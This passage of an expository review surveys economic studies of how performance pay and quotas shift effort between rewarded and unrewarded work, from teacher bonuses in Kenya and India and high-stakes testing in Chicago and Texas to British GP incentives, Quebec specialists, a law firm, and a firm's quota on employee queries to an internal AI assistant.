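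The results largely fit expectations. Profit from investment products rose by roughly 18 percent and from building society savings by 42 percent, while profit from loans did not change significantly. In small branches, where every employee sold every product, loan sales fell significantly as sales of the minor products rose, with both measured in euros of profit. This shift of effort may have been welcome, because staff had been neglecting the minor products.

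Better measurement still produced some gaming. Employees heard about the new system two months before it began and immediately started making more appointments, but profits rose only after the start date. Employees had apparently lined up customers and delayed the sales until they would be credited individually. Profit per employee also leaves out some outcomes, such as whether a customer later regretted a loan, and the trial did not measure those.

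Manthei and Sliwka also describe a 2012 field experiment by Iwan Barankay with furniture salespeople who sold the products of several firms. When one firm stopped telling them how they ranked, its sales went up, because salespeople had been avoiding the products for which they were ranked poorly. As described, no pay depended on the rankings, so this is some field evidence that feedback alone can move effort between tasks, in this case away from the task that had the feedback.

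### Whether workers expect anyone to look

Hong and colleagues think much of the disagreement arises from differences in whether the employer can see the unrewarded work. They recommend that an employer who can't pay for every part of a job at least observe the unpaid parts, and perhaps publish the findings.

Two trials suggest that people rewarded for quantity or speed are less likely to neglect quality when others can see it and know who did the work. In 2012, Hossain and List reported on quantity bonuses in a Chinese factory, for tasks where managers could see the quality. They found no evidence that workers traded quality for speed. A trial by Chetty, Saez and Sándor at an economics journal offers a closer comparison because the same referees wrote both for an editor who knew who they were and for authors who did not. When the journal paid referees to meet a deadline, their reports came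 in faster. The quality of their recommendations to the editor did not suffer, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

The rest of the evidence is less clear. The Chinese workers on piece rates had no more reason to fear inspection than those on a flat wage, yet their quality held steady. Slack or the distant target can explain that, but visibility can't. In the lettuce fields, everyone knew about the quality checks, but quality may still have fallen somewhat. The two studies in the Chinese factory also involved different tasks, and speed may have conflicted with care more in one than in the other. Only the San Diego experiment randomly varied what workers could infer about checking, but it used a game with points.

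What the employer can see also matters. Santiago's bus drivers had more crashes when they were paid per passenger, even though crashes are easy for a bus company to notice. A driver who cuts in to reach a stop first usually avoids a crash and gets the fares, and nobody at the company sees the risk he took. An inspector who sees only the occasional bad result may therefore protect quality less than one who sees how carefully people work.

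## Schools: results on rewarded and unrewarded tests

The same pupils often sit one exam that earns their teachers money or decides their school's rating, and another that carries no reward. The unrewarded exam can serve as an audit measure. It doesn't have to be secret, as a factory inspector's sampling does, because extra tests are normal in schools. A school that has simply attracted abler pupils should do better on both exams, so a gap between the two results needs some other explanation.

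An unrewarded test in the same subject can reveal teaching to the test, preparing pupils for predictable features of one exam, such as its usual topics or question format. Suppose a mathematics syllabus has 100 topics and the exam always covers the same 40. One year's class knows 20 of the tested topics and 30 of the others. The teacher then drops some untested topics to drill the tested ones, and the next class knows 30 tested topics and 20 untested. The exam score rises from 50 to 75 percent, but each class knows 50 topics in total.

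A second test that sampled all 100 topics would show no change, even though the teacher had shifted a good deal of effort between topics. An unchanged score on such a test can mean that pupils lost nothing or that their losses cancelled out their gains. To measure losses separately, researchers need to test something the rewarded exam leaves out, such as another subject.

Most of these studies report results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

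### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a randomised trial in 100 primary schools in western Kenya. In 1998 and 1999, a Dutch charity offered prizes, such as suits and tea sets, to teachers of grades 4 to 8 in half of the schools. The prizes went to teachers at the schools with the highest average scores on the district exams or the largest improvements.

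The charity also wanted fewer children to drop out, so its prize formula assigned enrolled pupils who missed the exam a score of 15 out of 100 in most subjects, less than the 25 they would probably have earned by guessing at random.

By the second year, the schools in the programme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others on the prize formula, but just as many of their pupils dropped out. The share of enrolled pupils who sat the exam, which cost about $2 to enter, rose by 7 percentage points. The average exam score was 38 and the formula counted an absent pupil as scoring about 13, so 7 more pupils per hundred sitting the exam raised a school's average by nearly 2 points. Higher scores among those who sat the exam added about 1 point. Glewwe and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the improvement on the formula to participation.

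Pupils in the programme also scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on the district exams, a marginally significant gain. On separate exams that the charity set, which did not count towards the prizes, the estimated effect was −0.02. The difference between the two estimates, which would suggest teaching to the test, is not statistically significant. In the second year, the charity also tested only English and mathematics, while the district exams covered seven subject areas. The largest gains on the district exams were in geography, history and Christian religion, where pupils have a lot to memorise. The charity's exams would not have measured those gains even if they reflected real learning.

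The charity's English test gives more direct evidence of exam technique. After some easy questions, it had 4 multiple-choice questions and 70 fill-in-the-blank questions. The programme raised the share of correct answers by 3.6 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and 2.2 points on the fill-in-the-blank questions. Only the multiple-choice gain was statistically significant, though it is based on just four questions. In exam-preparation sessions, teachers told pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question unanswered.

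Teachers did not change much else. They were absent about 20 percent of the time with or without the prizes. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the programme, but pupils' reports showed no increase. Headmasters did report more exam-preparation sessions, usually held in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays.

Since that time didn't come out of lessons, there is little reason to expect that pupils lost anything, and Glewwe and colleagues found no sign of a loss. The teachers seem to have added a little effort where it counted toward a prize, which isn't effort substitution, though it would disappoint a principal who hoped for better teaching.

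### Gains in unrewarded subjects in India

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, found broader gains in a study of 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh. In 100 randomly chosen schools, each teacher could earn a bonus based on how much their own pupils improved in mathematics and Telugu, the local language. In another 100, all the teachers in a school received the same bonus, based on the school's average improvement. The remaining 100 had no bonuses. The bonus was 500 rupees per percentage point of improvement, after a 5-point threshold in the first year, and averaged around 3 percent of a teacher's annual salary.

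After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in Telugu. They also scored 0.11 higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies, although neither subject affected the bonuses. In the first year, schools learned of these two tests only a week in advance, and the researchers told them the results were for research. By the second year, teachers knew that the tests were coming and wouldn't affect the bonuses.

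Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that the gains in mathematics and Telugu could account for the improvement in social studies. In science, pupils did about 0.05 standard deviations worse than those gains would predict, a marginally significant shortfall that may reflect some neglect. Progress in Telugu seemed to matter more than in mathematics, particularly for social studies, presumably because a child who reads better can use the textbook.

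This analysis is less reliable than the trial itself, because one teacher typically taught every subject to a class, and a teacher who worked harder all day would produce much the same pattern. Either way, pupils learned more science than they would have without the bonuses.

As in Kenya, the rewards did not improve teachers' attendance. Classroom observers saw no significant differences in teaching either. But 64 percent of teachers in the bonus schools said they had done special preparation for the end-of-year tests, compared with 32 percent in the other schools. They were also more likely to report assigning extra homework (42 percent against 20) and holding extra classes outside school hours (16 percent against 5).

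The Kenyan teachers' claims about homework are a reason to be wary of what teachers report about their own work. Muralidharan and Sundararaman defend their teachers' reports on the grounds that teachers who reported doing more had pupils who gained more. This correlation was strongest for extra classes, which an observer visiting during the school day would have missed. It was weak and not statistically significant for homework.

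### Why India and Kenya differed

| | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Prizes for the best and most improved schools | Bonus for each point of improvement |
| Typical number of teachers in a school | 12 | 3 |
| Teachers absent on a given day | About 20% | About 25% |
| Rewarded exams | Seven subject areas, mostly multiple choice | Mathematics and Telugu, mostly open questions |
| Unrewarded exams | English and mathematics, mostly fill-in-the-blank (second year) | Science and social studies |

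Muralidharan and Sundararaman suggest that incentives are less likely to do harm where teachers put in little effort to begin with, because the gain from extra effort can outweigh any distortion. Low effort may explain why the Indian bonuses did not hurt other subjects, but it can't explain why the results differed in Kenya, where teachers were absent nearly as often and arrived late to most of their lessons.

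The content of the exams is a more promising explanation. Teachers in both countries seem to have responded mainly with extra exam preparation, so what pupils learned would have depended on what the exams required. In Kenya, guessing well and memorising facts could raise a score. In India, a testing firm wrote new papers, and about 30 percent of the questions were "conceptual", meaning they tested a familiar skill in an unfamiliar way. Pupils in the bonus schools improved about as much on these as on textbook-style questions. They also did better on questions that had never appeared in an earlier test, so drilling on old papers can't explain the results.

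In the geometric version of the multitask model, the Indian exam was better aligned with the goal. Preparing for it also meant practising reading and arithmetic, which pupils needed in other subjects. However, the conceptual questions counted toward the bonus, so scores on them don't show how pupils would have done on an unrewarded test of the same subjects. Neither trial randomly assigned the type of exam.

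The Kenyan formula also gave teachers an easier way to win, which was to get more pupils to take the exam. In India, outside examiners tested the pupils at school, and about the same proportion of pupils missed the final tests with and without bonuses. Teachers there had to improve pupils' answers to earn a bonus.

Weaker rewards could also explain why the Kenyan gains were smaller, though not why they appeared mainly on the district exams. A winning Kenyan teacher received a prize worth roughly 2 to 4 percent of annual salary, similar to the average Indian bonus, but about half of the schools won nothing. With 12 teachers in a school, each teacher could also leave the work to others. In India, where schools were much smaller, shared bonuses raised scores in the rewarded subjects by 0.15 standard deviations after two years, compared with 0.28 for individual bonuses.

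Some of the difference may also be due to chance. The margin of error for Kenya's unrewarded exams in the second year runs from a loss of about 0.14 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.11, and a gain at the top of that range would be as large as India's gain in science.

### Paying for mathematics in Houston

An experiment in Houston produced some losses. In the 2010–11 school year, 25 schools chosen at random from 50 low-performing ones paid fifth-graders $2 for every mathematics objective they mastered. Pupils practised on worksheets and then had to pass a short computer test. Parents earned another $2 per objective and $20 for each meeting with a teacher. Teachers also received money for the meetings, as well as bonuses for test results. The other 25 schools had the same software but not these payments.

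Pupils mastered more than twice as many objectives as those in the comparison schools. When the researchers raised the payment per objective from $2 to $4 for four weeks without warning, pupils went from mastering about 2 a week to 3.5. But scores on the state mathematics test rose by only 0.08 standard deviations. Earlier randomised studies of the software had found that it did not improve test scores, so mastering objectives may have been a poor measure of learning.

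The average effect on reading, which was not rewarded, is uncertain. Fryer and Holden (2013), in *Multitasking, Learning, and Incentives*, reported a significant fall of 0.084 standard deviations. In a later draft, *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education*, Fryer, Devi and Holden (2016) reported a fall of 0.039, which is not significant. The 2016 draft also reports significantly lower scores in science and social studies, so reading is no longer the only evidence for effort substitution.

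The losses were concentrated among pupils who started with low mathematics scores. They mastered many more objectives than similar pupils elsewhere, but their mathematics scores did not improve, and their combined results in reading, science and social studies were 0.11 standard deviations lower. Pupils who started with high scores gained 0.18 standard deviations in mathematics, and their reading scores did not fall. Struggling pupils may have needed longer to finish each worksheet and earn the same $2, which would have left them less time for other subjects.

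Fryer and Holden found that a year after the payments stopped, the initially weaker pupils were 0.22 standard deviations behind in mathematics and 0.17 behind in reading. The basic multitask model does not predict this, since it implies that pupils should return to their old habits once the payments stop. Fryer and Holden suggest that the extra work taught these pupils that they were less able than they had thought, and that they then tried less hard. According to the 2016 draft, after two years the loss in mathematics had gone, but these pupils were still 0.13 behind in reading, a difference at the edge of significance. They might have stayed behind in reading because they missed a year of practice, but that would not explain the earlier drop in mathematics.

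These numbers are less precise than they look because the researchers assigned the payments by school rather than by pupil, and children in the same school share teachers and much else. Fryer and colleagues warn that some results change when the analysis accounts for this, though the contrast between stronger and weaker pupils holds up fairly well.

The Houston and Indian results are compatible. The Indian bonuses rewarded language as well as mathematics and went to teachers who had time to spare. The Houston scheme paid only for mathematics, and ten-year-olds with limited time for homework did much of the work.

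Fryer and colleagues also ran an experiment in Washington, DC, that paid middle-school pupils for attendance, good behaviour, interim tests and other things that help in more than one subject. Scores rose by about 0.15 standard deviations a year in both reading and mathematics. Paying for several useful habits may have kept pupils from neglecting one subject for another. But the two schemes ran in different cities with children of different ages, so the difference in results could also have other causes.

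Some rewards do not affect even the rewarded results. Fryer's *Teacher Incentives and Student Achievement* found no evidence from a trial in over 200 New York schools that bonuses for teachers improved student performance, attendance or graduation, or changed anyone's behavior. There is therefore little reason to expect that the bonuses made teachers neglect unrewarded work. The same applies to the envelope trial, where the piece rate made nobody faster.

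### High stakes in Chicago and Kentucky

Accountability laws and policies usually attach serious consequences to test scores. In the 1990s, Chicago ended its practice of promoting children to the next grade regardless of their results. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* explains that pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 had to reach a minimum standard in reading and mathematics on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills or attend a six-week summer school. The city also put low-scoring schools on probation.

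Scores on the Iowa test rose sharply, but Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found no comparable gain on a low-stakes state exam. He attributes the rise largely to skills specific to the Iowa test and to greater effort by pupils. Greater effort can raise scores without any change in teaching or any new learning, since a child who must attend summer school if she fails has a reason to check her answers.

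Jacob also found that teachers shifted away from science and social studies, which carried low stakes. The multitask model predicts this substitution of effort, but the Indian result was the opposite. Schools placed more pupils in special education and held some back before they reached a grade in which the test counted. These practices can improve a school's figures without improving anyone's education, though some of the children may have needed the extra help.

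Some teachers and school districts also gamed the tests outright. Glewwe and colleagues cite Jacob and Steven Levitt, who estimated that 4 to 5 percent of Chicago's elementary school teachers helped their pupils cheat, and that cheating increased after the tests began to carry high stakes. They also cite David Figlio and Joshua Winicki, who found that Virginia school districts served higher-calorie lunches on the days of important tests.

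The gap between rewarded and unrewarded results was larger in Kentucky. Daniel Koretz, an education researcher, estimated that a scheme there raised scores by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 70th percentile. He found much smaller effects on another test with no rewards attached.

In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob compared trends on state tests with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with low stakes. He found considerable score inflation, meaning larger gains on high-stakes tests than on low-stakes ones, in several states with quite different testing systems.

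Part of the gap between gains on a state test and gains on a national test reflects real learning. A state test is supposed to follow the state's curriculum, so a teacher who covers that curriculum well should raise scores on it more than scores on a national test with somewhat different content. Score inflation alone also doesn't show that teachers neglected untested material. Pupils in Kentucky may have learned slightly more in general while also learning a lot that helped only on the state test.

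Koretz and Laura Hamilton have also described how high stakes affect what a test score means. They concluded that evidence gathered while little depends on a test cannot justify using the test for accountability. A score, like the count of parts under a piece rate, can become a worse indicator once rewards depend on it. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), part of a handbook on testing, endorses their conclusion and extends the reasoning to the other figures that modern accountability systems derive from test scores.

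### Pupils near the pass mark

A teacher can also move effort from one child to another. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and a school's rating depends on how many pupils reach it. Helping a child go from 58 to 60 improves the rating, but helping one go from 30 to 45 or from 80 to 95 does not. A teacher who focuses on the rating may therefore neglect the progress of children who are sure to pass or very unlikely to.

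In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach studied test scores in Chicago after the city's own school reform and again after the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which held schools accountable for the share of pupils who reached a standard. They compared pupils who took an exam once it carried high stakes with similar pupils who had taken the same exam shortly before. Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably for children in the middle of the distribution. The lowest-achieving pupils did not score higher, and the evidence for the highest-achieving was mixed.

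Most of this is a failure to gain rather than a measured loss. Still, exam technique alone does not easily explain it, since a trick for answering multiple-choice questions should help weak pupils too. Teachers may have concentrated on the middle group because those pupils were easiest to teach, but the pass mark is a more obvious reason.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman designed the Indian bonus with this problem in mind. It depended on the average improvement of all pupils, so a point gained by a weak pupil counted as much as one gained by a strong pupil. Teachers could still have reason to favour the pupils who improved most easily, but they had no reason to give up on a child for being too far below a pass mark. After two years, the estimated gain was at least 0.1 standard deviations at every level of initial score.

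### Later schooling and earnings

In Kenya, the advantage on the prize formula disappeared in the year after the prizes ended. The gain on the district exams also shrank, but so many pupils had left the sample by then that the researchers could not rule out that all of the gain had lasted or that none of it had. Muralidharan and Sundararaman point out that the effects of almost all education programmes seem to fade when the programmes stop. They also cite studies of smaller classes and of the American preschool programme Head Start in which test gains faded but the children still did better years later. So a lasting benefit or harm may not show up in the next few years' scores.

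In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), David Deming, Sarah Cohodes and colleagues followed pupils from Texas high schools of the 1990s into adulthood. The state rated schools largely by pass rates, so a school faced more pressure when it was close to the boundary between two ratings. Pupils at schools that risked the lowest rating did better on the high-stakes exams. They were also later more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and they earned more at age 25. The pupils seem to have gained something useful beyond school, even if their schools taught to the test.

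Schools with a chance of earning a higher rating classified more low-scoring pupils as needing special education, which kept those pupils' results out of the rating. The pressure brought no overall benefit at these schools, and their low-scoring pupils went on to complete less education and earn considerably less. A school already close to a better rating could reach it by exempting a few weak pupils, whereas one trying to escape the lowest rating had to get more of them through the exam.

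## What happened when pay rules changed

Employers and insurers sometimes change what they pay for while the same people keep doing the same job. These natural experiments lack random assignment, but researchers can spend years rather than days observing people whose livelihoods are at stake.

### Windshields at Safelite

Until January 1994, Safelite Glass, the largest installer of car windows in the United States, paid its fitters by the hour. Over the next year and a half, it moved them to a piece rate averaging $20 per window, with a guarantee of about $11 an hour. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) compared the two systems using monthly records of 3,707 fitters. Average output rose from 2.69 windows a day to 3.23. After adjusting for the month and year, Lazear put the increase at 36 percent. A given fitter installed about 20 percent more after switching, and the rest of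 the increase came from changes of staff and the order in which Safelite switched fitters to the piece rate. The published version (Lazear, 2000) put the total increase at 44 percent.

*Multitasking at work*, a review by the economist Ann Bartel for IZA World of Labor, says that the quality of installations fell. Lazear's 1996 paper does not report a fall, but it contains no defect figures that could show one.

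The paper describes how Safelite dealt with faulty work. A badly fitted windshield usually broke soon afterwards, and the firm knew who had installed it. That fitter had to replace it in his own time and pay for the new glass before taking on any more paid jobs. Lazear describes a second system, in which the firm gave the repair to a randomly chosen fitter at the same shop, who did it unpaid. The fitters knew whose mistake it was, and they pressed anyone who caused too many repairs to improve or resign.

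Under these rules, Safelite measured quality as well as output, and poor work reduced a fitter's pay. Suppose a fitter can work 10% faster by taking less care, which earns him an extra $2 per window. Suppose also that a breakage costs him $80 for glass and $20 in lost earnings. Hurrying earns him more only if it raises the risk of a breakage by less than 2 percentage points. Safelite is therefore a poor test of whether piece rates lead people to neglect unrewarded quality, regardless of how its defect rate changed.

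A penalty for breakages also protects only against faults that someone notices and can trace. Silverman and Perekoppi, in *The High Quality of Piece Rate*, compared technicians on piece rates with those on hourly wages at a large home services firm. The piece-rate technicians finished jobs faster and had similar defect rates, but their customers were less satisfied. However, this may be because less obliging technicians preferred piece rates.

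A change of staff can easily look like a change in behaviour, as it did with sick leave at Safelite. Paid sick hours fell by almost 60 percent under the piece rate, but hardly at all for any given fitter. The drop came mainly from people who took a lot of sick leave being replaced by people who took less.

The output figures have weaknesses too. Fitters still on hourly pay served as a comparison group during the changeover, but low-wage areas switched first. The firm had also recently changed its management, which could have raised output by itself.

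### Professors who taught less and professors who left

De Philippis (2021), in *Multi-Task Agents and Incentives*, studied a natural experiment that gave university professors stronger incentives to do research. They moved effort from teaching to research, as the multitask model predicts when the two compete for time. The tighter requirements also led weaker researchers to leave. These tended to be weaker teachers as well, so their departure could hide some of the decline in teaching effort.

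A hypothetical department shows how these effects can offset each other. Students rate eight of its professors 7 out of 10 for teaching and the other two 4, for an average of 6.4. New research rules lead the first eight to prepare less for class, and their ratings fall to 6.5. The two weak teachers leave, and the department replaces them with professors who are also rated 6.5. The average rises to 6.5, although the eight who stayed are teaching worse.

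A researcher who looked only at the department's average would miss the neglect. Following the same professors over time would reveal it, but would leave out what students gained from the departures. This method also covers only the professors who stayed, who may have had less need to take time from teaching than those who left, since research presumably comes more easily to them.

### Rewarded and unrewarded care in British general practice

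In April 2004, the National Health Service began paying general practices for their results on more than 150 indicators under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. The indicators included measuring patients' blood pressure and screening the feet of people with diabetes. The payments made up 20 to 25 percent of practices' income, and because doctors typically owned their practices, the payments affected their own earnings.

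*Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) compared rewarded and unrewarded care with their trends from before the scheme. Unrewarded care kept improving at its usual rate in the first year, but by 2006–7 it was significantly below the level expected from its earlier trend. Doran and colleagues concluded that the scheme's improvements seemed to have come with small detrimental effects on care it did not reward.

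*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies and calculated how far each indicator departed from its earlier trend. The table gives the median difference in percentage points.

| Indicators | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| All, after a reward began | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| All, never rewarded | 0.0 | −1.9 |
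| Simple processes, after a reward began | +5.8 | +0.6 |
| Simple processes, never rewarded | +0.3 | −4.3 |
| Treatments, never rewarded | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| All, after a reward ended | −10.7 | −12.8 |

The shortfall in unrewarded care is mostly in simple processes, such as measuring blood pressure. Doctors may find these easiest to skip when they have to fit a list of rewarded checks into a short appointment. But Ho and colleagues took all 19 never-rewarded indicators from a single paper, apparently Doran's, so their figures don't independently confirm that paper's result.

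Care can also fall below trend and still be better than before. Suppose practices carried out some check on 60, 66 and 72 percent of patients in the three years before the scheme. A straight line through those figures reaches 96 percent four years later. If the true figure is then 90 percent, the check is 6 points below trend, even though a larger share of patients get it than before the scheme. Improvement has to slow as the rate approaches 100 percent. Ho and colleagues left 11 rewarded indicators out of the three-year results because their projections exceeded 100 percent.

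This is the main threat to Doran's result, because the scheme covered the whole country, leaving no unaffected practices for comparison. In a reply to critics, Doran's team agreed that a trial would have been better than introducing the scheme everywhere at once. They also noted that their model was not a straight line, but any projection several years ahead depends on the choice of curve.

Comparing rewarded care directly with unrewarded care cancels out any natural slowdown that affected both equally. For simple processes, the gap between the two after three years was about 5 points. But if doctors took time from unrewarded checks to do rewarded ones, the loss on the unrewarded checks would widen the gap and look like a benefit of the scheme. The gap is evidence that the reward mattered, but it can't show how much of the difference came from neglect.

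The end of the rewards provides a better comparison. The health service dropped many indicators in 2014, and Scotland abolished the remaining payments in 2016 while England kept its scheme. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023) used this difference to compare more than 800 Scottish practices with nearly 8,000 English ones in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*. Across the withdrawal studies that Ho and colleagues reviewed, recorded quality fell well below trend. The drop was largest for complex processes such as diabetic foot screening, at 46 points after three years.

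Ho and colleagues caution that changes in care are hard to separate from changes in record-keeping. A doctor who still examines patients' feet but no longer records it looks the same in these data as one who has stopped. The withdrawal figures also cover only work that doctors used to be paid for, so they don't show whether doctors returned to anything they had been neglecting.

*Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) describes how 29 of the 36 practices in Tower Hamlets, east London, left the national scheme, without losing money, for a local one meant to encourage more holistic care. Their scores on the national indicators fell slightly, but those indicators could not show whether care had become more holistic.

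### Paying Quebec's specialists for their time

Most specialist doctors in Quebec used to earn a fee for each service, the measured task, and nothing for teaching or administration. In September 1999, the provincial government weakened the reward for services by offering many of them a mixed scheme, which paid C$300 for each half-day in hospital plus fees that averaged 41 percent of the old ones. The half-day payment covered teaching and administration as well as patient care, but not research. A hospital department could join only if all its doctors voted for it.

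In *Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives* (2008), Dumont, Fortin and colleagues compared 423 specialists who switched with 1,697 who stayed on full fees, from 1996 to 2000. Data on the services the specialists provided came from billing records, and data on how they used their time came from a survey by their professional body. That body had no part in paying them, so they had little reason to exaggerate. As a check, Dumont and colleagues repeated the analysis with general practitioners on full fees as the comparison group.

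| Change among doctors who switched | Compared with other specialists | Compared with general practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Billable services | −6.2% | −3.9% |
| Hours with patients | −2.6% | −3.9% |
| Hours of teaching and administration | +7.9% | +18.1% |
| Hours of research | −14.7% | −18.6% |
| Income | +8.1% | +14.8% |

Compared with other specialists, the doctors who switched reduced the number of services they provided by more than they reduced their hours with patients, so their time per service rose by about 3.6 percent. IZA World of Labor interprets this as better care. Dumont and colleagues are more cautious because the doctors may have taken longer breaks or spent the extra time in ways that didn't help patients. Most follow-up visits also stopped earning a fee and disappeared from the billing records. The researchers left such services out of the count for all doctors, so they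 divided the hours spent on all patients by only some of the services.

When general practitioners are the comparison group, services and hours fall by the same proportion, so the extra time per service disappears. They are the weaker comparison group because their working hours were already on a different trend before 1999. Still, the evidence for better care depends on which doctors are used for comparison.

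Echevin and Fortin (2023) later studied hospital stays, readmissions and deaths, and found effects that varied by doctors' specialty. This is another reason not to treat minutes per service as a measure of quality.

The evidence for an increase in time spent on teaching and administration is stronger, but the increase was modest, at about half an hour a week in the main comparison, and only marginally significant. Most of it was in teaching.

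The biggest threat to these results is that the doctors chose the scheme. Those who switched were already billing less and spending more time on teaching and administration than those who didn't, so Dumont and colleagues compared each doctor with their own earlier record. They found no sign that the two groups of specialists were diverging before the reform, and no effect when they tested a made-up reform date in 1998. But a department about to take on more teaching would have had good reason to vote for the scheme that year, and this wouldn't show up in earlier trends. The results also don't show how doctors who stayed on full fees would have responded if the government had forced them to switch.

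The switch also raised the doctors' incomes by about C$17,000 a year, and they worked about an hour less each week. Some of the drop in services may therefore have happened because they could afford more time off, rather than because each service paid less.

### A law firm that wanted more than billable hours

Bartel, Cardiff-Hicks and Shaw (2017), in *Incentives for Lawyers*, studied an international law firm whose team leaders (partners or senior lawyers) earned 30 to 50 percent of what clients paid for their hours. The managing director complained that they thought only of their own output, and management struggled to get them to participate actively in meetings. In June 2007 the firm began to cut their share to 15 percent, while raising their salaries and adding a bonus for wider contributions, such as training junior lawyers, attracting business and helping to run the firm. Their average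 total pay hardly changed.

The leaders' non-billable hours rose by 7 a month, or about a third. Their billable hours fell by 7.6, though this drop was only marginally significant. They passed client work to the junior lawyers on their teams, who each billed about 9 more hours a month. A typical team has two juniors, so together they billed about 18 extra hours to replace the leader's 7.6. Bartel and colleagues had expected the juniors' increase to be larger than the leaders' drop, since juniors are less productive.

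The whole firm switched to the new plan at once, so Bartel and colleagues could compare the leaders only with their own earlier records. A recession also hit the firm's home country while the plan was in force, and the analysis adjusts for those months. A shortage of client work could have left the leaders with spare hours, but it would not explain why the juniors billed more.

A bigger problem is that the study measured the leaders' hours rather than what they did in them. Their bonuses now depended partly on appearing to do this kind of work, which gave them a reason to record more of it. The juniors' own non-billable hours did not change, so there is no sign they spent more time in training. They may have learned more from the client work they took over, but the study did not measure that.

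Basing bonuses on more measures doesn't always make a firm more profitable. IZA World of Labor describes a British distributor of heating and plumbing products that replaced a branch bonus based on profit with one based on 16 equally weighted measures, including customer and employee satisfaction. Sales and costs both rose relative to a similar division that kept the old bonus, but profits did not. Only branches with experienced managers became more profitable, perhaps because those managers knew which measures deserved attention.

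### When neglected work comes back

Unlike the usual case, the Quebec and law-firm cases involved a cut in pay for output, which helps to rule out other explanations. If quality falls after a factory introduces a bonus, the cause may be the bonus or the rush of orders that prompted it. A rush of orders can't explain why people would return to neglected work when their employer pays them less for output. Such a cut can also reveal neglect that nobody recorded at the time. The law firm, for example, had paid for billable hours since it was founded, so there was no earlier period for comparison.

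However, neither case shows that weakening a reward is enough to make people do more of the work they had neglected. Quebec's half-day payment covered teaching, and the law firm's bonus covered training and management, so people may have done more of this work because it now paid. Research in Quebec earned nothing under either scheme, and the doctors did less of it after their fees fell. An hour of research had always meant losing fees, and now it could also mean losing part of a half-day payment. The reform seems to have shifted the doctors' neglect from teaching to research.

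A closer test would replace a piece rate with pay for time, which favours no particular task. Helper, Kleiner and Wang (2010) studied such a change in manufacturing. According to Bartel and colleagues' summary, workers did 20 percent less of a task that was easy to observe and 16 to 19 percent more of one that was hard to observe. But production methods changed along with pay, and a factory that makes more varied products to stricter standards may get more careful work however it pays its staff.

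## Company records of quotas and deadlines

A quota or deadline makes one number or date matter far more than those around it, so people's response to it can show up in ordinary company records. Suppose a repair firm expects each technician to handle 50 calls a week. Without the quota, about as many technicians should handle 49 or 51 calls as 50. If a fifth of them log exactly 50, the quota is almost certainly the reason. Economists call such a cluster "bunching". A rush of calls just before the weekly count closes is similar evidence.

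Neither pattern shows what the technicians gave up. The spike at 50 calls would look the same whether they worked harder when they would otherwise have handled 45, stopped early when they would otherwise have handled 60, hurried customers off the phone, or logged one call as two.

In a book edited by Heckman and colleagues, the economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke describe a study by Gerald Oettinger in which undergraduates' results clustered just above the grade boundaries. They doubt that this was an efficient use of effort, but a student who revises for another evening to reach a B has presumably learned something. They also explain that researchers often study the timing and reporting of results because the details of the contract leave little room for any other explanation. A drawback of studying this behavior is that moving a date on a form may do the employer almost no harm.

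### Two hundred questions a month

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses unusually detailed records of how people met a quota at a large Chinese medical-device company. On 1 March 2025, the company opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 non-production employees. The assistant could search technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60.

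By the end of March, only 14.8 percent of employees had sent it even one query. The chief executive's office then required everyone to send at least 200 a month, or about ten every working day. Employees got a warning the first time they missed the target, and those who kept missing it faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay.

The share of employees who had tried the assistant rose to 46 percent by the end of April and 59.1 percent by the end of June, so about two in five had still never used it despite the threat of a fine. The requirement covered every branch at once, which left no comparison group to show how many would have tried it anyway, but a jump that large in the first month is hard to attribute to anything other than the requirement.

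Among employees who sent any queries in a given month, 12 percent sent exactly 200, the target, and 95 percent sent no more than 220, including people who fell well short of the target. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3 percent of the month's queries, and each of the last few days for 7 to 8 percent.

Gong and colleagues could also read the queries. They counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched an earlier one from the same employee in the same month. To judge relevance, they gave a language model each query's text, the employee's position, branch and department, and the firm's line of business, but not the date, the target in force or anyone's sales. The model sorted queries into three groups: clearly work-related, weakly work-related (such as a general question about spreadsheets), and personal or off-task (such as a request for a groom's wedding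 speech). Under the 200-query target, 31 percent of queries were repeated or off-task.

To check the model, three people independently sorted 1,000 randomly chosen queries. The model's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.815, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A second method, which compared the wording of each query with descriptions of the firm and the employee's role, gave similar results.

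These checks show what a query appeared to be about, but not whether the employee needed the answer. Someone padding her total could change one word to avoid an exact repeat, or ask work questions she could already answer. But some people repeat a question in the hope of a better reply, and people with access to a chatbot will ask it about dinner even without a quota. The 31 percent is therefore a rough estimate of the amount of gaming, and it could be too high or too low.

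### What disappeared when the quota fell

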